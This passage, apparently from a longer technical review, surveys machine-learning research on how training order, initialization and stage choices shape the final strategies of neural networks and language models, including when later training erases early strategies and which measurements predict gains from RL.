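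Brown and Young tested all 108 agents in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects. Some of these objects had a colour or shape that no agent had seen in training. Most agents showed a consistent order of preference, even though they had never had to choose between objects before. When Brown and Young gave each object a score based on three-quarters of an agent's choices, the scores predicted which object the agent would prefer in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

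An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross favoured crosses, but it also still favoured blue objects and diamonds. It therefore behaved differently from an agent trained only on the red cross, which shows that the earlier stage still mattered. The second stage did not reward the old preferences, but it did little to remove them. Its mazes contained no blue objects or diamonds, so the old preferences never led the agent to the wrong object.

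Early goals could also block later ones. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. The first agent was already heading for red objects, so it could earn the reward without learning much about the new shape. This resembles gradient starvation, except that the agent learned the interfering feature in an earlier stage.

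When two goals shared a feature, reversing their order could change an agent's preferences considerably. For example, agents often had a much weaker preference for the cross shape if the cross had been their second goal. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common.

### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young developed a method called latent policy gradients to predict an agent's preferences from its training history. It does not look at the network's 4.8 million weights. Instead, it represents the agent by ten numbers and simulates how each stage of training would change them. These numbers determine a value for every feature, and the value *v* of an object is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. If the maze contains only that object, the simulated agent reaches it with probability

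e*ᵛ* / (1 + e*ᵛ*)

Each simulated stage raises the value of its goal by gradient ascent on the reward. The reward includes a bonus for keeping choices somewhat random, so the value stops rising at a fixed target. The next stage starts from the numbers the previous one ended with.

A simplified version shows why order matters only when goals share a feature. Suppose every feature starts at 0, all features are equally easy to learn, and the target value is 1. Training on a goal then raises the values of its colour and shape equally until they add up to 1.

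| Training history | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then blue diamond | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Training on the red diamond first raises red to 0.5, so the red cross starts only 0.5 short of the target. Red and cross each rise by half of that gap, which brings cross to 0.25. If the red cross comes first, cross reaches 0.5 and stays there through the second stage. The order makes no difference for a blue diamond and a red cross, because they share no features and training on one leaves the values needed for the other at 0.

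The full method also lets some features be easier to learn than others, and lets training on one feature change the value of another. When Brown and Young fitted it to their data, shapes generally had more influence than colours, and the cross had the most. The fitted model has 57 parameters and covers 298 agents, including 190 that trained with a second, unrewarded object in some mazes.

The method correctly predicted the preferred object in about 88% of the pairs where an agent had a clear preference. A version that used only the last training stage was right in 77%, so the earlier goal clearly matters. But a version that used all the goals and ignored their order was right in 87%. The main measure of error showed the same pattern, at 0.151 for the full method, 0.153 without order and 0.204 with only the last stage. Guessing every outcome with equal probability gave an error of 0.368.

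So an agent's preferences depended heavily on what it had trained on, but much less, on average, on the order. One reason is that order should make little difference when an agent's goals share no feature, which was the case for half of the 96 two-stage agents trained without the extra object. Brown and Young also suspect that their method does not fully capture order effects. Order mattered more when they fitted the method only to single-stage agents and used it to predict two-stage ones, with an error of 0.185 for the full method and 0.202 for the version that ignored order.

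The first goal's persistence is a clear case of early training having a lasting effect despite the advantage of recent data. But each agent was trained with only one seed, and all of them used the same type of network and RL algorithm. The second stage also did not penalize the old preferences, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether goals persist when later training penalizes them.

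### Reasoning data in pretraining or later

Developers of language models have to decide when to introduce examples of reasoning. In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) pretrained four 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each. Dedicated reasoning examples made up a fifth of the data for three of the models and were absent from the data for the fourth. All four models then went through SFT on reasoning examples, followed by RL.

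The timing of the reasoning examples mattered, since thorough SFT did not let the model without early reasoning data catch up. That model fell further behind at each stage, and after RL the models with early reasoning data led by 19% on the hardest tests. Making the SFT stage larger did not close the gap, and adding more SFT examples of mixed quality lowered mathematics scores by an average of 5%.

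The amount of data might explain this lead, but recency cannot, because every model finished with SFT and RL. The models that trained on reasoning examples in pretraining trained on more of them in SFT, so they had more reasoning data in total. A cleaner test of order would train two models on the same examples, one during pretraining and the other during SFT.

The most useful kind of data also depended on the stage, with diverse examples bringing an 11% gain in pretraining and high-quality examples a 15% gain in SFT. Akter and colleagues also tried adding a small high-quality collection to a diverse pretraining mix. The addition made little difference after pretraining, but after SFT that model was 4% ahead of one pretrained on the diverse mix alone. As in Lu and colleagues' study, a test between two stages could have missed a difference that appeared in the next.

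There is less evidence on whether an early advantage lasts through RL when the later stages are identical. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) tested this briefly with a mid-trained model that was about two points ahead on a software-repair test after SFT and kept that lead through 20 steps of RL. With one seed and so few steps, this result shows only that the start of RL did not erase the advantage.

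### RL with and without SFT first

SFT normally comes before RL, and RL often raises pass@1 while lowering pass@k for large *k*, as described in the previous section. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, argue that the SFT stage causes the drop in pass@k. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and saved checkpoints throughout. They then trained copies of these checkpoints with RL alone, SFT alone, or SFT followed by RL. The main experiments used school-level word problems similar to those in GSM8K.

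RL worked very early in pretraining, raising pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18% at the checkpoint after 4 billion tokens. From 10 billion tokens onward, RL alone did about as well as SFT followed by RL, even without using worked solutions. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, RL failed to improve the model with some seeds. Bansal and colleagues left those runs out of their main results, so the 18% describes only successful runs. The failures are also a sign of path dependence in the narrow sense, since the failed and successful runs used the same recipe with different seeds.

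In the standard pipeline, SFT raised both pass@1 and pass@32. RL then raised pass@1 further but slightly lowered pass@32. When RL started directly from the same pretraining checkpoint, it raised both. Both pipelines ended with RL, so the final stage cannot account for the difference. Bansal and colleagues suggest that SFT had already shown the model solutions to the same questions, so RL mainly refined them, whereas without SFT the model had to find its own solutions.

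However, the wider range is relative to the starting point. SFT had already raised pass@32 substantially before RL began, and the two pipelines finished at about the same level. Some of the gain from direct RL may come from learning to answer in the expected format, since the untrained checkpoints needed eight worked examples in the prompt to answer reliably, and the RL reward partly depended on formatting. Pass@32 is also a less demanding test of range than the hundreds of attempts Yue and colleagues used.

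SFT does not necessarily limit the range of solutions. Bansal and colleagues used one worked solution per problem in their main experiments. When they used all the available solutions, about 23 per problem, SFT alone achieved a higher pass@32 than RL alone or SFT followed by RL.

On harder mathematics problems, direct RL was less effective than SFT. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical and reasoning text to pretraining made the gain from RL much larger. A model with four times as many parameters started with better scores but gained little more from RL than the smaller one.

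The main comparisons do not include RL followed by SFT, so they cannot show what reversing the two stages would do. Bansal and colleagues did find that combining the stages, by averaging an RL update and an SFT update at every step, gave different results from running them in sequence. At every checkpoint they tested, combined training gave a higher pass@32 than SFT followed by RL when both used one worked solution per problem, but its pass@1 was lower than with RL or SFT alone. It also avoided the loss of 5 to 8 points on general tests that occurred in every pipeline with a separate SFT stage.

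*Primitives and Paths* cites research in which checkpoints with higher accuracy after SFT became weaker models after identical RL, which makes it harder to choose a starting point for RL.

### Reordering the pretraining data

Order seems to matter less when researchers rearrange the data within pretraining. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining: An Analysis of Learning Dynamics*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters on 300 billion tokens. They divided the text into fixed blocks and changed only the blocks' order. One order was random, and the other three sorted the blocks from low to high by the age at which people typically learn the words, by how common the words are, or by how varied the verbs are. Blocks that scored low on these measures were generally easier for the models to predict.

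To compare the course of training, Elgaar and Amiri calculated 14 statistics of the weights at each checkpoint and fitted a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that divides a sequence of measurements into a few recurring states. With five states, the 14-million-parameter models went through the same sequence of phases under all four orders, but the time they spent in each phase differed. For example, sorting by word frequency kept them longer in the second phase, while the other two sorted orders kept them longer in the third.

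This is evidence, though quite coarse, against the idea that each order sends a model down a different route. The phases come from properties such as the size of the weights, and two models with similar statistics could still use different strategies. The analysis also covers only the smallest model size.

Some individual abilities did differ. Averaged over the five model sizes, models trained with the verb-variety order were about 9 points more accurate than randomly ordered ones on a test of questions beginning with words such as "what". Models trained with the word-frequency order were about 14 points less accurate on phrases such as "at most five". But Elgaar and Amiri trained more than one seed only for the two smallest sizes, and results on these narrow tests varied irregularly from one size to the next, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

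Such comparisons can require many runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the Greek fine-tuning study discussed earlier, average scores varied by 7.7 points across three seeds. The researchers therefore calculated that they would need about 11 runs of each recipe to reliably detect a difference of 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect one of 3.2 points. Scores may vary less across pretraining runs than across fine-tuning runs, but if each order is run only once, a difference of a few points is weak evidence that order matters.

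Elgaar and Amiri also reversed the verb-variety order for a 31-million-parameter model. Average accuracy on eight tests was lower for most of training, and the original order's advantage late in training disappeared. The text was the same, so the order caused the difference. But recency could explain it, because the original order ended with text that used a wide variety of verbs, while the reversed order ended with more code, lists and markup. Sorting also changed when the model saw each source, such as medical abstracts or programming sites, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of difficulty, subject and recency.

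Sorting helped most clearly by making training more stable in small models. With random order, their loss fell at first but rose again late in training, as the output layer became increasingly unbalanced. The sorted orders largely avoided this imbalance. Runs of 10 to 60 billion tokens were too short to show the problem. At 410 million parameters, the difference in stability had almost disappeared, and two orders compared at 1 billion parameters also differed only slightly.

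## When does later training erase an early strategy?

Longer training erases the effects of early training only if it changes the weights that carry them, and once a network fits its data, further training may change those weights very little. Yet some ordinary training settings completely remove the effects of a bad start, and some early strategies disappear even though they still work.

### Forgetting the starting weights

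In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) measured how much a trained network still depends on the scale of its random starting weights. They trained ResNet-9, a small image network, on CIFAR-10 with 25 different scales and ten seeds at each scale, and averaged the test accuracy over the seeds. Initialization memory is the gap between the highest and lowest of these 25 averages.

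The gap was large under plain gradient descent on random batches (SGD) with a low learning rate, which makes each step small. With 128 images per batch, every scale of starting weights led to at least 99.5% training accuracy, but test accuracy ranged from about 85% for the smallest starting weights to 58.6% for the largest, an initialization memory of 26.5 points. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 left the gap essentially unchanged.

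Adam, a method that adjusts the step size separately for each weight, reduced the gap to 4.3 points with the same learning rate and number of passes. Changing the settings could also erase the effect of the starting point under SGD. The table gives SGD's initialization memory in percentage points.

| SGD setting | 16 images per batch | 128 images per batch |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.001 | 22.8 | 26.5 |
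| Learning rate 0.01 | 9.7 | 23.8 |
| Learning rate 0.1 | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| Learning rate 0.01, weight decay 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Das and colleagues chose the slow setting as a diagnostic, and practitioners would not normally use it. A standard, well-tuned SGD recipe had an initialization memory of 0.0 points and the best test accuracy in the study, 94.2%. That recipe used a high learning rate, momentum, weight decay and randomly altered copies of the images.

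### Why some settings forget faster

A network with two weights shows what these settings do. Suppose its output is the product *ab* and the correct output is 1. Any pair of weights whose product is 1 fits perfectly. If the training steps are infinitely small, *a*² − *b*² never changes. Weights that start at *a* = *b* = 0.1 therefore both end at 1, while weights that start at *a* = 2 and *b* = 0 end at about 2.06 and 0.49.

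Real steps have a finite size, and this slowly breaks the rule. Let η be the learning rate and *g* the slope of the loss with respect to the output. The gradient is *gb* for the first weight and *ga* for the second, so one step multiplies *a*² − *b*² by

1 − η²*g*²

With η = 0.001 and *g* = 1, the difference shrinks by one part in a million. As the errors vanish, *g* goes to zero and the shrinking stops. Random batches can keep *g* fluctuating, and it fluctuates more when the batches are smaller, so large steps and small batches both help later training erase an early strategy.

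Weight decay of strength λ shrinks the difference between *a*² and *b*² by a fraction of about 2λη per step, even when no error is left. Adam also changes the difference, because it rescales the two gradients separately and the changes to *a*² and *b*² no longer cancel. The resulting change per step is proportional to η instead of η².

Das and colleagues therefore propose measuring forgetting by summing a quantity over all training steps instead of counting passes through the data. The quantity is η²/*B* for SGD, λη for weight decay, and η for Adam, where η is the learning rate, *B* the batch size, and λ the weight decay coefficient. For SGD with a low learning rate and 128 images per batch, the sum is only 0.0007 after 300 passes and 0.012 after 5,000, so the extra training adds little forgetting by this measure. With weight decay and a learning rate of 0.01, the gap was still 17.4 points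 when the sum of λη reached 0.94, but less than 1 point when it reached 4.7.

The clocks come from simple linear networks and only roughly describe real networks. For example, when the SGD clock read 4.7, a gap of 9.7 points remained, far larger than the gap at the same reading on the weight-decay clock.

Initialization memory is also a narrow measure. It records only accuracy, averaged over seeds, so even when it is zero, individual networks can make different predictions, as Summers and Dinneen's did. The result shows that training can erase one effect of the starting point on accuracy, but not that every run learns the same strategy.

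### Language models that drift apart and back together

Comparing predictions is a more sensitive test than comparing scores. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared five of the ten PolyPythias seeds at each model size, up to 410 million parameters. They measured how differently two models predict the next token with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If one model gives token *s* the probability *p*(*s*) and the other gives it *q*(*s*), the divergence is

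KL(*p*, *q*) = Σₛ *p*(*s*) log(*p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*))

The KL divergence is 0 when the two models make identical predictions. If the first model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the second gives them 50% each, it is about 0.37. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged it over pairs of models trained with different seeds and over several thousand positions in a text.

The models went through four phases:

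1. Until about step 16, all of them gave every token nearly the same probability.
2. Between steps 16 and 256, they quickly became more alike as they learned how common each token is.
3. Between steps 256 and 2,000, they began to use context, and quickly grew apart.
4. After that, they slowly became more alike again.

Larger models reconverged faster. The smallest models never reconverged, and ended training about as far apart as they had started. The loss fell steadily throughout training, so during the third phase the models all got better at predicting text while becoming less similar to one another.

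This resembles Hebbar and Hubinger's diagram of two runs that diverge but end up alike. A comparison of the models at step 2,000 would have overstated the lasting effect of the seed, at least for the larger models.

Reconvergence was uneven, however. Models trained from different seeds came to make similar predictions for common tokens and for function words such as "the". Their predictions were less similar for nouns, verbs and adjectives, and ended further apart for rare tokens than before training. Fehlauer and colleagues saw broadly the same phases on a grammar test, and the last two phases in a family of BERT models.

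The cause of the reconvergence is uncertain. The models began to reconverge at about the time they formed induction heads, which are attention heads that copy from earlier text. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that these heads may stabilise training, but they did not intervene on the heads to test this. The KL divergence compares only the models' outputs, so it cannot show whether their internal strategies also converged.

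### What later training leaves behind

Traces of the seed remain even in larger models with nearly identical scores. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, trained three one-billion-parameter models on the same 100 billion tokens, changing only the seed. A classifier could tell which model had written a text 46.1% of the time, against 33.3% by chance. Word counts alone gave 44.5%, so most of the detectable difference was in how often the models used particular words. When only the starting weights differed, the classifier's accuracy fell to 39.9%.

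Some of these traces may predate training. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, gave untrained transformers random text and recorded each model's most likely next token. One model with 1.2 billion parameters predicted the same token for 10.2% of the inputs, from a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Changing the random seed changed which token was predicted most often. The paper reports that these preferences survive extensive training well enough to identify the seed a model started from.

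A preference for certain words is a much smaller difference than a new way of solving problems, and the classifier was still wrong more than half the time. A brief early intervention can also have a more useful lasting effect. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, models trained for their first 500 steps on artificial sequences of brackets, in which each closing bracket had to match an earlier opening one, and then on ordinary text for about 95 times as many steps.

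The 3-billion-parameter models trained first on brackets still led by 1.6 points on one dataset and 1.2 on another after 100 billion tokens, about the same as after 21 billion. The lead averaged 0.6 points for models with 7 billion parameters. In shorter runs, 500 extra steps on ordinary text gave almost no benefit, so the brackets themselves mattered, apparently by helping the models retrieve information from earlier in a text. Most comparisons used one run of each kind, but the lead appeared at every point measured in the long runs.

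The bracket training gave the models a skill that was also useful for ordinary text, so later training put no obvious pressure on them to lose it. To learn when later training erases an early strategy, researchers need a task in which another strategy competes with it.

### The rise and fall of in-context learning

In-context learning means working out a task from examples in the prompt, without changing the weights. A model can instead rely on knowledge stored in its weights during training. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) used a task that allowed both strategies. Each prompt contained eight labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by a ninth image to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the model could copy their label. Each character also kept the same label throughout training,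 so the model could memorise the label instead.

Two tests distinguished the strategies. In one, the researchers assigned the labels 0 and 1 to the characters at random in each prompt, so memorised labels were useless. In the other, they omitted the ninth character from the examples, so there was nothing to copy.

In-context learning appeared first, then faded as the model came to rely on stored knowledge. The training loss kept falling throughout, so a developer who watched only the loss would have missed the change. An earlier study with the same settings had stopped after 500,000 steps, before in-context learning peaked. Deeper networks lost the ability about as quickly as shallower ones, but wider networks and those trained on more kinds of characters lost it more slowly.

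Moderate weight decay preserved in-context learning for as long as the experiment ran, and performance that depended on stored knowledge faded instead. Singh, Chan and colleagues conclude that in-context learning needs smaller weights than using stored knowledge does. Weight decay therefore favours whichever strategy can do the task with smaller weights. In this case that was the older one, even though weight decay helps networks forget their starting weights.

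This is the reverse of grokking, because a general strategy gives way to one that works only on familiar characters. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains such changes as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. In one of the paper's tasks, the model predicts the next ball drawn from an urn. It can estimate the mixture from the earlier draws, which works for any urn, or identify which of the training urns they came from. The second strategy is more accurate on the training urns but requires the model to store them all.

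In a simplified version of the argument, suppose that storing the urns adds 1,000 units of complexity and reduces loss by 0.01 units per training example. The total reduction in loss exceeds the added complexity after 100,000 examples. Doubling the number of urns would double the added complexity and make the reduction per example smaller, because a larger collection looks more like urns in general. If the reduction per example halved, the switch would take four times as long.

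Wurgaft and colleagues found that the time before a model switches from a general method to a specialised one grows faster than the number of tasks. With three fitted constants, their full model closely predicted the outputs of transformers throughout training on three kinds of task. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar explanation by measuring the complexity of transformers as they made this switch.

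### Rivals that share parts

An early strategy can also depend on the one that later replaces it. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) studied a two-layer transformer on prompts with only two labelled examples. In-context learning again appeared and faded, but its replacement was a hybrid. The model used the label it had learned in training only if that label appeared somewhere in the prompt. When the researchers swapped the two labels in the prompt, the model followed the prompt early in training and the memorised labels at the end.

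Both strategies used the second layer to find the right label and copy it to the output. The first layer determined which strategy the model followed. During in-context learning, its heads attended from each token to the one before it, which linked each label to the preceding image. Later, they attended from each token to itself, which removed this link.

To confirm this, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues put the finished second layer into earlier checkpoints. All but the earliest checkpoints behaved almost as before. By contrast, fixing the first layer at any point in training kept the balance between the strategies from changing.

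The later strategy helps the earlier one form through the layer they share. On data that only in-context learning could solve, the model made almost no progress for a long time, but it learned quickly when given the finished second layer from an ordinary run. In-context learning might have shaped that layer earlier in the run, so the team also took second layers from a run in which only the hybrid strategy could work. Layers from a limited period, between about 10 million and 32 million training sequences, still made in-context learning possible.

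If the model fully learned the hybrid strategy before it saw the ordinary data, in-context learning never appeared. But models that did learn in context also ended up with the hybrid, so the order of training affected which strategies appeared along the way but not the final one.

A small equation helps to explain why the switch happens. Let *I* be the error of in-context learning and *C* the error of the hybrid. Leaving out the shared parts and the competition for the first layer, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues model the loss as

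(*I* + μ) · *C*

where μ is the disadvantage that in-context learning has even when fully learned. The push to reduce *C* is proportional to *I* + μ. If *I* falls from 1 to 0 and μ is 0.1, that push drops from 1.1 to 0.1. The hybrid then improves slowly, but it does improve. If μ is 0, the push vanishes and the model keeps the strategy it learned first.

The researchers tested this by removing the likely source of the disadvantage. In the ordinary data, the model had to match two different drawings of the same character, which is harder than matching identical images. When they made one of the examples identical to the image in question, in-context learning persisted. It also persisted in a larger, 12-layer model with the same change, at least for the length of the run. This is good evidence that the early strategy had faded because the competing strategy was slightly better, not simply because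 training had gone on for so long.

These experiments used small transformers and artificial tasks. Large language models use in-context learning and stored knowledge side by side. Singh, Chan and colleagues suggest that the many rare words in natural language may delay any loss of in-context learning, but they did not test language models.

### Raising the learning rate again

A better strategy may exist and still not form because the training steps are too small. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, tested whether larger steps could restart learning. The effect of a step depends on the size of the weights, since adding 0.1 changes a weight of 1 by 10% but a weight of 10 by only 1%. They therefore used the effective learning rate, which for Adam is

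η / ‖θ‖

where ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the weights. Weights often grow during training, so the effective learning rate can fall even if η stays the same. The team kept the size of the weights fixed and raised η again, a method they call re-warming.

Researchers first trained a small transformer on a fifth of all addition problems modulo 117. At a low learning rate, the network memorised its examples and failed on new ones. Raising the rate to 0.01 and then lowering it triggered grokking, even after several hundred thousand steps. Raising it to only 0.001 did not, and changed the network's internal activity much less.

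The network could therefore still learn, and the memorising solution had lasted because the steps were too small. In David's terms, re-warming supplied the outside shock that a locked-in system needs. In a version of the network with normalization layers, however, large steps produced a general solution only after the researchers also reduced the scale of those layers.

The method also worked on networks that had first learned from too little data. Lyle and colleagues trained image networks on 10% or 50% of CIFAR-10, then on the whole dataset. Networks trained this way usually generalise worse than networks given all the data from the start, but with re-warming and a fixed weight size they reached the same final accuracy. This case is easier than the one in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, because the early images were fewer but still sharp.

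In reinforcement learning, repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate improved scores in several Atari games but made training unstable in others. It helped more consistently when the cycles stopped early and training continued at a low rate. When the agents updated their networks less often, repeated cycles usually ended with about the same score as one gradual decrease in the learning rate.

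Other methods restore plasticity by changing the weights directly. One resets units that contribute little. Another, shrink and perturb, shrinks all the weights and adds random values. Penalties can also keep the weights near their starting values. In some of Lyle and colleagues' RL experiments, agents recovered faster from learning-rate re-warming than from resets.

None of these methods targets a particular strategy, so they could remove useful abilities along with unwanted ones. The risk may be greater for heavily pretrained language models, since changing their weights can do more damage, as explained earlier. Lyle and colleagues did not test re-warming on such models.

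### Which conditions favour erasure?

There is better evidence on how to preserve plasticity in language models than on how to restore it. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of weight decay, then fine-tuned them on 12 tasks. Models with more than the usual weight decay of 0.1 generally learned the new tasks better, although extreme values harmed pretraining.

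Han and colleagues found that the weight decay that was best for pretraining was not always best for later learning. For a billion-parameter model trained on 140 tokens per parameter, a weight decay of 0.1 gave the lowest pretraining loss, but 0.3 gave the best average result after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. The study measured how well the models learned new tasks. It did not test whether they gave up old strategies, and a model could learn a new task while keeping them.

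The evidence for each condition is therefore different:

| Condition | Measured | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Large or noisy steps | They reduced initialization memory in image networks and triggered grokking in a small transformer | They would also replace early strategies in large language models |
| Weight decay | It removed initialization memory but preserved in-context learning | It favours the strategy that needs smaller weights, whether old or new |
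| Surviving plasticity | Language models with more weight decay in pretraining learned new tasks better | They would also give up old strategies more easily |
| An advantage for the new strategy | In-context learning persisted when researchers removed its likely disadvantage | Early strategies in large models persist when later training gives no rival an advantage |

The last inference would explain why Brown and Young's maze agents kept their first goals, since the second stage of training never penalised those goals. But a strategy's advantage matters only if training can act on it. Even in the toy model of RL where training eventually settles on the best-rewarded action, a run that learns from samples may end before it tries that action.

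## Can the outcome be predicted or steered before training ends?

As earlier sections showed, the checkpoint with the highest score can end up behind a lower-scoring one after further training. A developer with enough computing power to continue training only one checkpoint therefore needs a measurement that predicts how well each would do with more training. Developers may also be able to prepare a checkpoint so that later training works better.

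### When a higher score leads to a worse model

Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, trained hundreds of models with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) followed by reinforcement learning (RL) and tested them on seven mathematics benchmarks. When they varied the SFT stage for one 8-billion-parameter Llama model and kept the RL stage the same, scores after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in scores after RL.

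Repeating a small set of examples many times raised the SFT score, but the model then gained less from RL. In one comparison, models trained on more varied, unrepeated examples scored about 5% lower after SFT and about 6% higher after RL. But in most experiments, two passes through half the examples worked better than one pass through all of them, both before and after RL. Training only on the shortest examples also raised the SFT score quickly, because those examples resembled what the model already wrote, but scores after RL were lower than with randomly chosen examples.

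SFT substantially raised a Qwen3 model's score, but after subsequent RL the model often scored no higher than with RL alone, and sometimes clearly lower.

Kang and colleagues found two better predictors. One is the loss on examples of the same kind as the SFT data but held out of training. With too much repetition, this loss rose, a sign of overfitting, even while the benchmark score kept improving. The other is pass@64, which they estimated from 256 attempts per problem. If a model solves a problem in only 4 of those attempts, its pass@1 on that problem is 1.6%, but 64 attempts drawn at random from the 256 would include a success about 69% of the time. Pass@64 can therefore reveal abilities that barely show up in pass@1.

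The table shows how well each measurement predicted the ranking of models after RL. A rank correlation of 1 would mean a perfect prediction.

| What varied in SFT | Model | Score after SFT | Held-out loss | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount and repetition of data | Llama, 8 billion parameters | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Amount and repetition of data | Mistral, 12 billion parameters | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
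| Choice of examples | Llama, 8 billion parameters | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral, 12 billion parameters | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

Held-out loss has no entry in the last two rows because each dataset has its own held-out examples, so the losses are not comparable.

Bansal and colleagues likewise found that pretraining checkpoints with a higher pass@k generally had a higher pass@k after RL. But pass@k is a less reliable predictor when the training method changes. In *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared 19 models that had been trained on logic puzzles using different versions of the SFT loss. For one small Qwen3 model, the version with the best score after SFT had the worst score after RL, and pass@k did not always rank the versions correctly either. *PriFT* (2026) reports a milder case, where an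 alternative to ordinary SFT produced a stronger checkpoint that gained less from RL.

### Why a better average can hide a gap

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, offer a theoretical reason why pass@k can be more informative than the loss. They define a model's coverage profile as

Cov*ₙ* = P( π(*y*|*x*) / π̂(*y*|*x*) ≥ *N* )

Here *x* is a prompt, π is a source of good responses, *y* is a response drawn from π, and π̂ is the model. The formula gives the share of good responses that the model is at least *N* times less likely to produce than the source is, so a lower value is better. Chen and colleagues prove that a low value is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-*N* sampling to work, where best-of-*N* sampling draws *N* responses and keeps the best one. They expect RL to need something similar.

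A model with a lower loss can have worse coverage. Suppose, for example, that every question has one right answer. Model A gives that answer a probability of 13.5% on every question. Model B gives it a probability of 100% on 90% of the questions but only 1 in 22,000 on the rest. The average loss on the right answers is 2 for A and 1 for B, and B also has a much better pass@1. With 100 attempts per question, however, A solves almost every question, while B still solves only about 90%. RL could make A's occasional successes reliable, but on the remaining 10% of questions B would produce almost no correct answers for RL to reinforce.

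When Chen and colleagues trained models to reason about graphs, the loss kept improving while coverage sometimes got worse, and coverage was the better predictor of success with many attempts. Developers usually cannot calculate coverage because they do not know the true probabilities of good responses, but they can measure pass@k as a practical substitute.

### Complete solutions and component skills

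If a model never solves a problem, its pass@k is zero whether it lacks a necessary skill or has every skill but fails to combine them. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu proposes measuring full solutions and component skills separately. Full-solution support is how often the model produces a complete correct solution within a realistic number of attempts. Primitive coverage is how reliably it carries out each component skill when the prompt specifies the step and supplies whatever that step needs. Qu uses the lowest success rate among the components because one weak skill can block the whole solution.

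The two measurements define three regimes:

- **Amplification:** the model has the component skills and sometimes produces complete solutions. RL can make those solutions more common.
- **Composition-limited:** the model has the component skills but rarely or never combines them into a solution. It may need examples of combinations, or easier problems first.
- **Acquisition-limited:** the model lacks at least one component skill and rarely or never produces a solution. It probably needs further supervised training before RL.

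A model that solves the problem but fails the component tests probably uses a method the tester did not expect, or has memorised the answers.

Qu tested the framework on three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, using two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, wrapping around after 9. Applying them in that order turns 52841 into 28415 and then 58415. The test problems combined two to four operations, and the RL reward required every intermediate string to be right.

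All the models in the table below could perform each operation alone almost perfectly. They differed in how many examples of combined operations their supervised training included. The table gives their success rates before and after the same RL, averaged over three seeds.

| Model | No combined examples | 100 combined examples | 300 combined examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% → 0% | 6.4% → 45.2% | 75.1% → 98.8% |
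| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% → 0% | 4.6% → 31.1% | 19.2% → 86.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% → 47.6% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 96.0% → 98.9% |

Without combined examples, neither Qwen model improved, even though both had mastered every component. Gemma did improve, although it too had failed all 9,600 attempts on the test problems before RL. It may have improved because RL had a few successes to build on: in the training logs, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Testing a model on a separate set of problems can therefore miss successes that RL could build on.

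The component tests were less informative than the framework suggests. Some models were trained on the first operation on its own, but on the second only within 300 examples that combined the two. They scored close to zero on the second operation alone, yet used it correctly in some complete solutions. RL raised their success rate from under 1% to between 17% and 40%. Qu accepts that the experiments do not show that primitive coverage predicts anything that full-solution support does not. Primitive coverage may be more useful for deciding what to teach a model that never succeeds.

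### How common must success be?

Full-solution support matters because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. With groups of eight, a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts would have at least one success in about 0.8% of groups, compared with about 34% for a model that succeeds once in 20. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL, warns that a run with no successes looks just like a slow start, and advises developers to check that rewards vary within the early groups.

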